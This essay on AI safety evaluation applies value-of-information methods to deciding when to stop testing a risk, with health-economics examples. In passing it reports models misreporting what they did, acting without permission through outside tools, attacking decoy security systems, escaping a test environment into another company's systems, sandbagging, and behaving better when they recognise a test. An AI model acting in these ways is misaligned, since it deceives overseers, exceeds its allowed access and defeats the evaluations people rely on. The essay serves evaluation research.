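# When to stop measuring a risk that is already established

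## What evaluators decide, and what it means for a risk to be established

Companies that build large AI models test them before release to find out whether a model could cause serious harm or help a person cause it. These harms include biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, and models that act against their instructions. An evaluator is a person or team that tests an AI system to inform a decision about it. Some evaluators work for the developer, some for public institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and some for independent groups such as Apollo Research. All three kinds tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the work of each.

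There are few evaluators, new models come out every few months, and much of the testing covers harms that evaluators already accept as real. Another round of tests on such a harm may still be worth running, or it may only confirm what everyone has already acted on while some other harm goes unexamined. Telling these cases apart requires some definitions.

### Threat models, thresholds and tests

A threat model describes how an AI system could lead to a harm, including who or what causes it, the steps involved and the result. To be usable, it must be specific enough to test. For example, a person with basic scientific training, working alone, might use a model to plan and carry out the steps needed to obtain a known pathogen. Evaluators can then ask which steps this person could not manage unaided and whether the model makes them possible. "AI could help terrorists" is too vague for this.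 *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares the actor's money, skill and materials to a partly built ladder, to which AI adds rungs. A novice and a state laboratory start with different resources, so the same model can help one a great deal and the other hardly at all.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two such levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat,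 or if it can run the whole engineering cycle on connected equipment without a human. OpenAI committed not to release a High model until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk, and to have safeguards in place for a Critical model even during development.

Safeguards are measures that reduce harm from a capable model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter and monitor what users ask, restrict the strongest abilities to trusted customers, and guard the model against theft.

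To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests that take few resources to run. For each test, staff set in advance a score that would indicate that the model may have crossed the threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for "deep dives", which include attack exercises by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outsiders. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

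All such results depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through prompts, tools, time and computing power. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a security test on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a common type of memory flaw. Another team gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. A success therefore proves that a model has an ability, but after a failure, other testers or better tools might still bring the ability out. For this reason, OpenAI treats the result of any one elicitation effort as a lower bound on what the model can do.

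An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help. It is closer to the threat model than quizzing the model is, but it needs participants, supervision and sometimes a laboratory.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

The tests described so far measure capability, or what a model can do, while alignment tests measure how far a model does what people want. At OpenAI, alignment tests can also block a model. According to the company's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra, it had introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it internally.

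In late September 2026, OpenAI planned to launch a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the release (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The new model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. She said it was also more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services where that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite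 Meet the Bar'*).

These reasons come from OpenAI itself, which may have had commercial motives it did not mention. Still, this is a very clear case of a test changing a decision, because the company gave up a planned launch of a product that was better than the last one in most ways.

Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had made the opposite decision about another model. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an alignment test in which staff gave models very hard hacking exercises and placed decoys nearby to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests in which it was told to develop exploits. GPT-6 Astra never did, and OpenAI called it its most aligned model to date and released it. Alignment results could differ from one model to the next, and OpenAI acted differently in the two cases.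 It was already established by then that AI systems sometimes deceive their users, but OpenAI did not know whether a particular model did so too often to release.

### Three senses of "established"

People who call a risk established may mean any of three things. First, they may mean that the harm is possible because a model can weaken a real obstacle on a credible path to it. A single good demonstration can show this. Second, they may mean that the risk has passed the level at which those responsible should act now rather than wait for more evidence. Third, they may mean that the size of the risk is known, including how often the harm would occur, how bad it would be, and the margin of error.

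Help with viruses is a case where the first holds and the third does not. CSIS reports a study in which nonexperts tried to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, using either a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or the internet alone. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of success. But in a trial with 153 people in a physical laboratory, using models from mid-2025, researchers found no significant effect of AI on whether participants completed the several stages of the work.

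Neither number gives the size of the risk. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the effect of multiplying them by 4.7 depends on the starting success rate. As a hypothetical example, if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the rate with the model would be about 34%, and if 50% had succeeded, it would be about 82%. A person with a written protocol also still needs materials, technique and many repeated checks to produce a virus. The laboratory trial had 153 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect, and its results cannot put a limit on what people might do with later models. Even if AI removes an obstacle on this path, it is still very unclear how much more likely it makes an attack.

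A risk can be established in the second sense before it is established in the third. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was the first of its models to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In assessments led by human experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. That was enough to bring in stronger safeguards, without an estimate of how many attacks per year the model would cause. Under the company's framework, staff start work on safeguards even before a formal finding if a model appears likely to cross a threshold.

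The second sense is the one that matters for stopping, so the term "established risk" is best reserved for a risk that people believe is likely enough that the available tests would not change what they do about it. Whether a risk is established therefore depends on the decision being made. The same evidence may be ample for installing a filter, which is cheap, but far too weak for cancelling a product. Whether a risk is established also depends on the available tests, because a better test could make the question worth asking again.

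### Four things that can stop

"Stop measuring" can mean ending a single test run, no longer retesting each new model, dropping a particular test, or ending all work on a threat model. A reason that justifies one of these decisions may not justify another.

Evaluators can end a single run once the data answer its question. If the question is whether a model can break into a certain kind of system at all, one verified success is enough, and a hundred more attempts would only measure the success rate. A string of failures is a much weaker reason to stop, as the climb from 5% to 100% on the memory flaws shows.

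To stop retesting each new model, evaluators need grounds for applying an old finding to it. OpenAI's framework applies to a new or updated deployment only if there is a plausible chance that the model will reach a threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not already address. A smaller model derived from one that fell short of the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. This is sensible for capabilities because they tend to rise from one generation to the next. If a model reached a threshold and the safeguards are in place, its successor has probably reached it too. A good alignment result does not carry over so easily. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment than its predecessor, and a team that relied on the earlier model's results would have missed the decline.

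Retiring one test from the evaluation portfolio (all the tests a team runs or could run, across all its threat models) requires a reason to do with the test itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was also worried about contamination (the model might have met the answers in training), so its staff built a new version from 20 more recent flaws to keep measuring the same ability. According to the AI news publication Transformer, Apollo Research found that Astra recognised Apollo's tests as tests so often that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. This is a reason to distrust the tests, but it doesn't support treating the model's alignment as settled.

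Ending all work on a threat model is the largest step, and it has to be justified by the harm and by who else is dealing with it. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because it judged that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI continued to study persuasion and police political misuse by other means. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "harmful manipulation" among its risks, including influence operations and election interference. Dropping a threat model from one programme may therefore only move it to another, and it is worth asking whether anyone there is testing for it.

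### What continuing costs

The main reason to stop testing is that tests use resources, most obviously staff time. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes expert attack exercises as slower and more expensive than standard question sets. Laboratory trials take even more time and money. Tests also use computing power, and good elicitation uses more of it because it requires long runs with tools and many attempts at each task.

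More testing can also delay a release. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That was probably time well spent, but the delay was a drawback for more than the company. People who defend computer networks also had to wait for the model, which they wanted to use to find flaws before attackers did.

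The tests that nobody runs are easier to overlook. In 2025 OpenAI listed five areas that could contribute to severe harm but did not meet its criteria for regular tracking. One was sandbagging, where a model performs differently on a safety test than it would under real conditions. Money and computing time spent on one more biology test cannot also go to a test for sandbagging. Not all resources can be moved this way, since a virologist cannot simply switch to studying sandbagging, but a team's budget and its managers' attention are still limited.

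Finally, testing can itself do harm. To see everything a model can do, evaluators often use a version that almost never refuses, which would be more useful to a thief than the public version. In July 2026, CSIS recounts, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Whether a further test is worth these costs depends on who will use the result. Another biology score may not affect any decision by a developer that already applies its strongest biological safeguards. A legislator considering whether to require DNA suppliers to screen their customers might still learn something from that score, as might a public institute advising a government. Before each proposed test, evaluators should therefore ask which decision the result could change and who would make it.

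## How to calculate whether another test is worth its cost

Once evaluators know which decision a test could change, they can estimate how much the change would be worth. The method began in business statistics with Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), which combined probabilities with costs to calculate how much data is worth buying. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) brought the idea into engineering. Health economists now use it to decide whether a treatment needs another trial, and most of the real cases below come from their work.

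The value of information is how much the expected outcome of a decision improves when people decide after a measurement rather than before it. The expected outcome is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a model that may be able to help someone cause serious harm. If the risk is real and the developer does nothing, the loss will be 100. Safeguards cost 10 and prevent the whole loss. Both figures are in the same unit, such as millions of dollars.

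Let p be the developer's prior, which is the probability they assign to the risk being real before any further test. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 100 × p, while safeguards cost 10 whether or not the risk is real. The developer should therefore install them if p is above 10%.

At a prior of 30%, doing nothing would lose 30 on average, so the developer installs the safeguards and pays 10. A test that is never wrong would have a 30% chance of showing a real risk, in which case the developer would still pay 10. Otherwise the developer would pay nothing. The average cost would fall from 10 to 3, and the difference of 7 is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). No test can be worth more than this to this decision, so the developer can turn down any proposal that costs more than 7 without looking at its design.

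*Expected Value of Sample Information to Guide the Design*, which applies the method to clinical trials, gives the general formula. Write a for an action, θ for the unknown facts, U(a, θ) for how good the outcome is if someone takes action a and the facts are θ, and E for the expected value:

EVPI = E{ maxₐ U(a, θ) } − maxₐ E{ U(a, θ) }

In the first term, the decision-maker picks the best action after learning the facts, while in the second they have to pick one action without knowing them.

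Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the available test correctly classifies 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, and that 300 of every 1,000 models like this one are dangerous. The test flags 270 dangerous models and 70 safe ones, so 79% of flagged models are dangerous and the developer installs safeguards on them. It clears 30 dangerous models and 630 safe ones, so only 4.5% of cleared models are dangerous. This is below 10%, so the developer leaves the safeguards out. Safeguards for the 340 flagged models cost 3,400, and the 30 dangerous models that were cleared cause 3,000 in losses. The total is 6,400, or 6.4 per model, compared with 10 without the test.

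The saving of 3.6 is the expected value of sample information, or EVSI. It is what one particular imperfect test is worth before anyone subtracts its cost. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* the formula is, with z for the result of the test:

EVSI = E{ maxₐ E( U(a, θ) | z ) } − maxₐ E{ U(a, θ) }

The inner average uses the beliefs the decision-maker would hold after seeing result z, and the outer average covers all possible results. Analysts do this calculation before running the test, so they have to assume how often the test is wrong.

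The expected net benefit of sampling is the EVSI minus the cost of the test. With an EVSI of 3.6, a test that costs 1 has a net benefit of 2.6, so the developer should run it. If the test costs 5, the developer should not run it, even though 5 is less than the EVPI of 7. A test that costs more than the EVPI is not worth running, but one that costs less is worth running only if its EVSI exceeds its cost.

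### When a test is worth nothing

Now suppose the prior is 95%. A perfect test would save the developer the cost of safeguards 5% of the time, so EVPI is only 0.5. Out of 1,000 such models, 950 are dangerous, and the imperfect test wrongly clears 95 of them. It also clears 45 of the 50 safe ones. A reassuring result therefore cuts the probability of danger from 95% to 68% (95 of the 140 cleared models). Safeguards are worth installing at anything above 10%, so the developer would install them after either result, and EVSI is 0.

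In any decision, a test is worth nothing if the same action, b, is the best choice after every possible result. The first term of the EVSI formula is then the expected outcome of b, averaged over the results. People's beliefs after each result, weighted by how likely that result is, average to their current beliefs. (In the example, an 86% chance of moving to 99.4% and a 14% chance of moving to 67.9% average to 95%.) The first term therefore equals the expected outcome of b before the test. The second term has the same value, because an action that is best after every result is also best on average, which makes b the best choice before the test.

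A test's accuracy matters here only because a more accurate test is more likely to have a result that would change the action. At a prior of 95%, even a test that is right 99% of the time leaves a 16% risk after a reassuring result, so it too is worth nothing. Conversely, a test has some value if at least one possible result would make a different action better. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), a working paper on a commercial AI system, states the principle in both directions and credits it to Raiffa and Schlaifer and to the statistician David Blackwell.

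Health researchers sometimes express the same idea as a trigger point. *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* describes a programme expected to save 1,868 years of healthy life, compared with 1,500 if the same money were spent elsewhere. More research could change the decision only if it showed that the programme's effect was below the trigger point. This was unlikely, so the research would save only 59 years of healthy life on average, and a funder should pay no more than $17,800 for it.

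The argument depends on the list of actions being complete. Suppose the safeguards prevent only half of the loss, and the developer could also withhold the model, which costs 50 and prevents all of it. At the prior of 95%, withholding is the best choice. A reassuring result lowers the probability to 68%, which makes releasing the model with safeguards the better choice. The test is now worth 0.85, but someone who left withholding off the list would have calculated 0.

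People often leave out options when they first describe a decision. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through how a fictional robotics company might decide whether to let an AI agent write code for its products. Writing down the decision, its context, the system and the safety argument led them to change the decision, the system and the argument. The people who ran this exercise also designed the method, so it is only modest evidence, but it suggests rechecking the list of options when the calculation gives another test a value of zero. A developer can usually also delay a release, limit it to some customers, or add one safeguard and leave out another.

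### How stakes, costs and accuracy move the range

In the original example, the test is worth nothing at a prior of 95% and 3.6 at a prior of 30%. The priors at which it stops being useful are easier to find using odds. A test that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9 if it flags the model and divides them by 9 if it clears the model. The 10% threshold is odds of 1 to 9. A reassuring result can bring the odds below that threshold only if they start below 1 to 1 (a prior of 50%), and an alarming result can bring them above it only if they start above 1 to 81 (a prior of about 1.2%).

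The test therefore has value only for priors between about 1.2% and 50%. Its value peaks at 7.2 at the threshold and falls to zero at both ends of that range. If the test costs 1, it is worth running only for priors between 2.4% and 44%. A developer who thinks the risk is slightly more likely than not to be real has no use for this test. For deciding on safeguards, the risk is already established, even though the developer is still very unsure whether it exists.

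The range moves when the numbers change:

| Loss if the risk is real | Cost of safeguards | Test is right | Install above | Test has value between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 90% | 10% | 1.2% and 50% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 90% | 1% | 0.1% and 8.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 10% and 90% |
| 100 | 1 | 90% | 1% | 0.1% and 8.3% |
| 100 | 30 | 90% | 30% | 4.5% and 79% |
| 100 | 10 | 70% | 10% | 4.5% and 21% |
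| 100 | 10 | 99% | 10% | 0.1% and 92% |

A larger loss lowers the range of priors in which the test can change the decision. If the loss is 1,000, a prior of 10% is too high for the test to matter. A graver harm can therefore justify less study, because when a cheap safeguard prevents a very large loss, the developer should install it on thin evidence and keep it even after one reassuring test. More study makes sense when safeguards are expensive. If they cost 30, the test can still change the decision at a prior of 79%.

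A weaker test is worth running over a narrower range of priors. One that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing at a prior of 30%, where the better test was worth 3.6.

Many capability tests are much better at proving danger than at proving safety, because a model may fail only as a result of poor elicitation. If a test never flags a safe model but misses half of the dangerous ones, for example, a reassuring result only halves the odds that the model is dangerous. Above a prior of 18%, that is too small a change to affect the decision, so the test is worth nothing. Below 18%, the test has some value however small the prior is, since a single success by the model would settle the matter. Such tests are therefore useful for discovering a risk that people doubt, but nearly useless for clearing a model they already suspect.

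However, rejecting tests one at a time would be a mistake. At a prior of 60%, the original test is worth nothing on its own. But if two such tests were both reassuring, the risk would fall to 1.8% and the developer could leave out the safeguards, so the pair is worth 2.7. The developer would need the second test only if the first was reassuring, which happens 42% of the time. These figures hold only if the two tests' errors are independent. If a model fails the tasks in both tests for the same reason, such as missing tools, the second result adds little.

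### Different decision-makers, different thresholds

The people who use a result may face different costs. Suppose a legislator is considering a law that costs 50 and would prevent the same loss of 100. The law is worth passing if the risk is above 50%. If the prior is 60%, a reassuring result would lower the risk to 14%. The developer would still keep its safeguards, so the test is worth nothing to it. The legislator would drop the law, so the test is worth 15 to the legislator.

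Several people can use the same test result, so an evaluator who publishes one should count its value to everyone who might act on it. But adding those values together can count the same prevented loss twice. If a developer's safeguards have already prevented the loss, a law passed in response to the same result prevents nothing more at that company, and the test is worth something to the legislator only because of other developers who have no safeguards.

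Thresholds also differ because people bear different shares of the loss. A developer that would bear only 20 of the 100, and that considers only its own losses, should install safeguards only above 50%. At a prior of 30%, it could sincerely say that the evidence was too weak to act on, although the case for acting was strong for society as a whole at anything above 10%. It would also find the test useful at priors of up to 90%. So when a developer asks for more evidence before acting, part of the reason may be that others would bear most of the harm.

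### Statistical significance and the need for more research

Claxton (1999) argued in *The irrelevance of inference* that doctors should choose the treatment with the better expected outcome, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. A significant difference is, roughly, one that would be surprising if there were no real effect. Doctors have to give patients something now, even if it is only the existing treatment. Their uncertainty matters instead for deciding whether to collect more evidence for later decisions.

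In *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis* (2001), Claxton, Neumann and colleagues illustrated this with donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The trial they relied on had lasted only 24 weeks, so they modelled the disease over about four years. Valuing a year of full health at $50,000, they estimated that the drug would bring a net benefit of $1,220 per patient, with a 32% chance that it was not worth its cost. The usual standard allows only a 5% chance of error, so by that standard the benefit was not significant and doctors should have kept to existing care. Keeping to existing care would have given up an expected $1,064 million across the American patients who might use the drug.

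Yet the EVPI was $339 million, so more research might also have been worthwhile. The right course was to adopt the drug and, separately, to consider another study. The calculation also helped to show what to study. Learning how long the drug kept working was worth up to $270 million, whereas repeating the old trial would only have given a more precise estimate of the drug's effect in the first 24 weeks, which was worth up to $84 million.

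The 153-person laboratory trial of AI help found no significant effect, but that does not show that safeguards are unnecessary, because they can be worth installing at a 10% chance of real danger. Even after a significant result, the decision to stop testing depends on whether another test could still change what someone does.

Ignoring cost also makes it hard to ever stop testing. *Bayesian approaches to the value of information* (Claxton, 1999) pointed out that the standard method of choosing a trial's size leaves out the cost of adding participants, which amounts to giving information an infinite value. Researchers who study how to run trials better had five criteria for deciding whether to evaluate a method again, but evidence in the field is so sparse that the criteria would rarely have led anyone to stop. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* (2026) added a sixth criterion, based on the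 value of information.

Claxton and colleagues make an exception for choices that are hard to undo. If adopting a treatment commits money that nobody can recover, waiting can be better even when the treatment has a small expected advantage. Similarly, an AI developer cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, after publishing them. The calculation should therefore include the value of still being able to decide against publishing after a test. It doesn't need to include this for a filter that the developer can remove next month.

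### Where the numbers come from

This calculation relies on guesses, but writing them down lets other people challenge them. Nobody has observed 1,000 similar models and counted the dangerous ones, and the size of the loss may be just as uncertain. Claxton and colleagues also faced the objection that their numbers were invented. No controlled study had measured how long donepezil went on working, so they used estimates from 13 clinical experts and gave them a wide margin of error. They replied to critics that refusing to estimate the effect still involves an assumption about it. A regulator who considers only the first 24 weeks in effect assumes that the drug then stops working, which many experts would have found hard to believe.

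This reply shows that people should state their assumptions, but stating them doesn't make them right. The experts knew the disease and had trial data, but evaluators who estimate the chance of a kind of attack that has never happened have much less information.

The developer in the example does not need an exact prior, only to know whether it falls in the range where a test has value. If informed people put the risk anywhere between 60% and 95%, a single test is worth nothing to any of them, even though they disagree a great deal. If their estimates run from 20% to 60%, some have reason to want the test and others don't. The team then has to look at why they disagree, or compare the price of the test with its value at several priors.

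A prior that is too high or too low can lead to a worse decision. A team that sets its prior at 60% when the evidence supports 30% will skip a test worth 3.6. A team that sets it at 30% when the evidence supports 60% will run the test and remove the safeguards if the result is reassuring. But the risk is then still 14%, so on average the team ends up 1.8 worse off than if it had installed safeguards without testing, even before counting the cost of the test. Choosing a low prior to keep an open mind is therefore not cautious.

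Evaluators should also repeat the calculation with the lowest test accuracy they find plausible. If a model can recognise a test and behave well during it, a 90% accuracy figure taken from other models could be far too high. If the test has no value at 70% accuracy, evaluators need to improve it before they run it again.

### Deciding whether a trial is worth funding

Some health researchers have applied EVSI to a funding decision. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence* (Homer, Shen and colleagues, 2018) covers a bladder test that doctors may give women before surgery for leaking urine. Britain's National Institute for Health Research had commissioned a pilot study to help decide whether to run a full trial. In the pilot, staff at seven British units randomly assigned 222 women to have the test or not.

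The bladder test clearly changed what doctors did: 74% of the women who had it went on to surgery, compared with 94% of the others. Average costs were £138 lower with the test, but this difference was not statistically significant. There was no clear difference in the women's health after six months, so the study could not show whether the test led to better treatment.

Homer and colleagues then calculated that a full trial would have an expected value of sample information (EVSI) of £30 million. Running it would cost £1.8 million, and delaying improvements in care until the results were in would cost another £8.9 million. That left a net gain of about £19 million at the ideal trial size of 404 women.

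This estimate was rough, because fewer than half of the women had filled in the health questionnaires both at the start and after six months. When the researchers repeated the calculation with a second questionnaire, going without the bladder test looked better, the EVSI was £61 million and the ideal trial size was 416 women. The two results favoured opposite policies but supported a trial of about the same size, so the case for a trial is fairly convincing even though the exact sums are unreliable.

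The delay cost almost five times as much as running the trial. An AI developer that holds back a useful model during testing should count that delay too. If the model is already in use without safeguards, the developer should instead count the harm that may happen before the result arrives.

A study's design can also determine whether it is worth doing. *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* (2025) compared 24 possible trials of an online programme for keeping weight off. Most would have cost more than their results were worth. The best, a large two-year trial open to people from every weight-loss service, would have had a net benefit of about £13 million. Much of a trial's cost is fixed, so making it larger or longer adds relatively little to the total cost. An evaluation team may get more from one thorough test than from several small ones that could not change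 anyone's mind.

### When nobody can act on the result

So far we have assumed that the decision-maker can act on whatever the test shows, but often they can't. Zhang and Esposito consider a company that can repair its AI agent after evaluating it. If the company has no capacity for repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, evaluation cannot reduce its losses, and the company loses whatever the evaluation costs. This follows from the result above, because the company will take the same action whatever it finds. Zhang and Esposito conclude that a company cannot judge its evaluation budget separately from its repair budget. They also derive how often to retest a system that changes.

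More capacity for repairs does not always make evaluation more valuable, however. In one of their examples, an agent has one of two faults, each equally likely. The fault will cost 10 if nobody repairs it, and each repair costs 1. Engineers who have time for both repairs can make both, for a net gain of 8. If they knew which fault was real, they would gain 9, so the information is worth 1. Engineers who have time for only one repair would gain 4 on average by guessing and 9 by knowing, so the information is worth 5. If they have no time for repairs, the information is worth nothing.

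Zhang and Esposito also studied a real agent, Zara, which interviews job applicants by voice and video for the recruitment company micro1. From March to August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, roughly one every fortnight. The company changed the version in use only three times in that period, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. The estimated share of interviews with a critical failure rose from 2.8% in late March to 6.3% in early May, and the next change came more than two months later. To Zhang and Esposito, it looks as though the problem had already been found but not yet repaired.

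The evidence for that reading is fairly weak. The researchers acknowledge that a company that prefers to bundle its changes into a few releases would leave the same record, and they did not estimate the value of evaluation from these data. The failure rate also began to fall in May, before the next recorded change, so something other than a recorded repair seems to have lowered it. The researchers checked whether engineers tended to change the code soon after reviewers finished a batch and found no such pattern, but in their simulation the check detected a real link only 37% of the time.

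Counting releases can also miss a decision not to release something. The reviewers scored a development version of Zara, and their average rating fell from 8.5 out of 10 in mid-May to 2.9 at the end of June. That fault never reached the public version. The reviewers' scores may have prevented its release, which would make the evaluation useful even though it led to no visible change, or the engineers may have found the problem themselves. Nobody recorded which finding led to which decision. A team that keeps this record can check later whether its tests changed anything.

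## When the test is exhausted but the question is not

A team that records how its tests affect decisions may find that one test has changed nothing for a year. Each new model gets about the same score, and the developer makes the same decision each time. This may be because the evidence has answered the question. But it may also be because the test can no longer tell models apart, or never could, in which case the question may still be unanswered. The scores look alike in both cases, so the team has to work out how much it could have learned from any result.

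### What a clean result is worth

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of the same result if the model is safe. Multiplying the prior odds of danger by this ratio gives the new odds. In the worked example, a flag had a ratio of 9 and a clearance had a ratio of 1/9. A result with a ratio of 1 is equally probable either way, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

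Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this to red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output from a model. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that any single result could shift the odds, given a fixed testing budget. The ceiling has separate values for evidence of safety and evidence of danger. When testers use a fixed list of prompts, the strongest evidence of safety they can get is a result with no harmful answers.

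Suppose a dangerous model gives harmful answers to a share d of the prompts and a safe model to a smaller share s. The chance that the dangerous model gets through n independent prompts without a harmful answer is (1 − d)ⁿ, and for the safe model it is (1 − s)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is therefore:

[(1 − d) / (1 − s)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used list, has 520 prompts. If a dangerous model fails on 0.1% of prompts (d) and a safe one on 0.05% (s), the dangerous model would have a clean result 59% of the time and the safe one 77% of the time, a ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the model had a 50% chance of being dangerous would lower that estimate only to 44% after a clean result. If both failure rates were ten times higher, the ratio would be 0.07 and the estimate would fall to 7%.

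Clean results are weaker evidence when a harm is rare, because the test would probably miss it anyway. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts, a test of 520 prompts will usually not produce one.

The same formula shows how many prompts a team needs. To bring the ratio down to a target τ (the Greek letter tau), n must be at least:

ln τ / ln[(1 − d) / (1 − s)]

When s is half of d and both are small, this is close to −2 ln τ / d, so a harm ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts. Dividing the odds by ten takes 458 prompts if d is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1%, and 460,514 if it is 0.001%.

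The target should come from the decision. The developer in the worked example installs safeguards if the risk is above 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. At a prior of 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, a clean result would need a ratio of 0.074 to bring the risk below that level:

| Harm rate if dangerous | Harm rate if safe | Risk after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to get below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
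| 1% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 517 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 54% | 5,202 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 59% | about 52,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.0005% | 60% | about 521,000 |

The same 520 prompts can change the decision in the first row but are almost useless in the last. If a developer reported only "no harmful outputs in 520 prompts", readers couldn't tell which of the four cases applied.

Kaur assumes that a team could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. At that limit, a clean result cannot even halve the odds that a model is dangerous if a dangerous model's harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. A developer with inexpensive automated scoring might run more, but ten times as many prompts would only extend the test to harms ten times rarer. Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons risk falls below that rate, because nobody has good measurements of those rates.

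The choice of s matters less. Kaur sets it at half of d because safety reports most often claim a reduction of that size. Comparing the dangerous model with one that never gives a harmful answer would roughly halve the number of prompts needed at each rate.

A clean result puts an upper limit on the harm rate for prompts like those tested. After 520 clean prompts, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. That limit may be low enough for rude answers, but it is too high for instructions that could help kill thousands of people, because a million requests for them could still produce more than 5,000 harmful answers.

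### Why a sharper procedure beats a longer list

Running more prompts is usually an inefficient way to improve a weak test. A test's strength depends on the gap between how often it finds harm in dangerous models and how often it finds harm in safe ones. Suppose a team of experts, given a week with a model, would get a harmful result from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Their failure would be one-ninth as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one. If each prompt on a list draws a harmful response 0.1% of the time from a dangerous model and 0.05% of the time from a safe one, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide equally strong evidence of safety.

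Even if the experts usually succeed against dangerous models, their failure is evidence that a model is safe only if they succeed less often against safe ones. If they succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, five separate failures are weaker evidence than the single failure above. If they succeed against 90% of both, a failure provides no evidence either way. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations rather than measurements, but they show why the attack success rates that developers publish are hard to interpret without a comparison.

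To measure the first of these rates, testers need a positive control, a model that definitely has the dangerous ability. If their procedure often fails to bring out the ability in that model, then failing to find it in a new model is little evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such controls but almost never report how often their procedures bring out the ability in them. The rate for safe models is harder to estimate, because testers first need a model they have good grounds to call safe.

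Changing the scoring can also help, but only if a stricter judge also counts borderline answers. Adding up or relabelling the same answers cannot extract more evidence than they contain. The stricter judge will find harm more often, so finding none is more informative. The result then also covers borderline answers, so the team has to check that these are relevant to the harm it cares about.

### When a thousand prompts are not a thousand trials

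All of these figures depend on the trials being approximately independent. The formula raises the chance of a harmless answer to the nth power, which is correct only if one answer does not help predict the next.

Test authors often write many prompts from a few templates, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers in the same group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones. At harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result would then have a ratio of about 0.46 instead of 0.07, so it would roughly halve the odds instead of dividing them by almost 14. The correction is approximate, but this kind of dependence always makes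 a clean result weaker evidence.

Expert attacks raise the same problem. An expert who tries a hundred prompts has run only one trial if they chose each prompt based on the last answer. A second trial would require another expert to start from scratch without knowing what the first one did.

The worst case is a model that recognises the test and behaves well throughout because of it. All of its answers then have the same cause, so asking more questions adds almost no evidence. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes this as a current problem in its *Progress Report* (2026). It reports that models typically detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result. METR is considering highly realistic simulations as a remedy but is unsure whether they are feasible.

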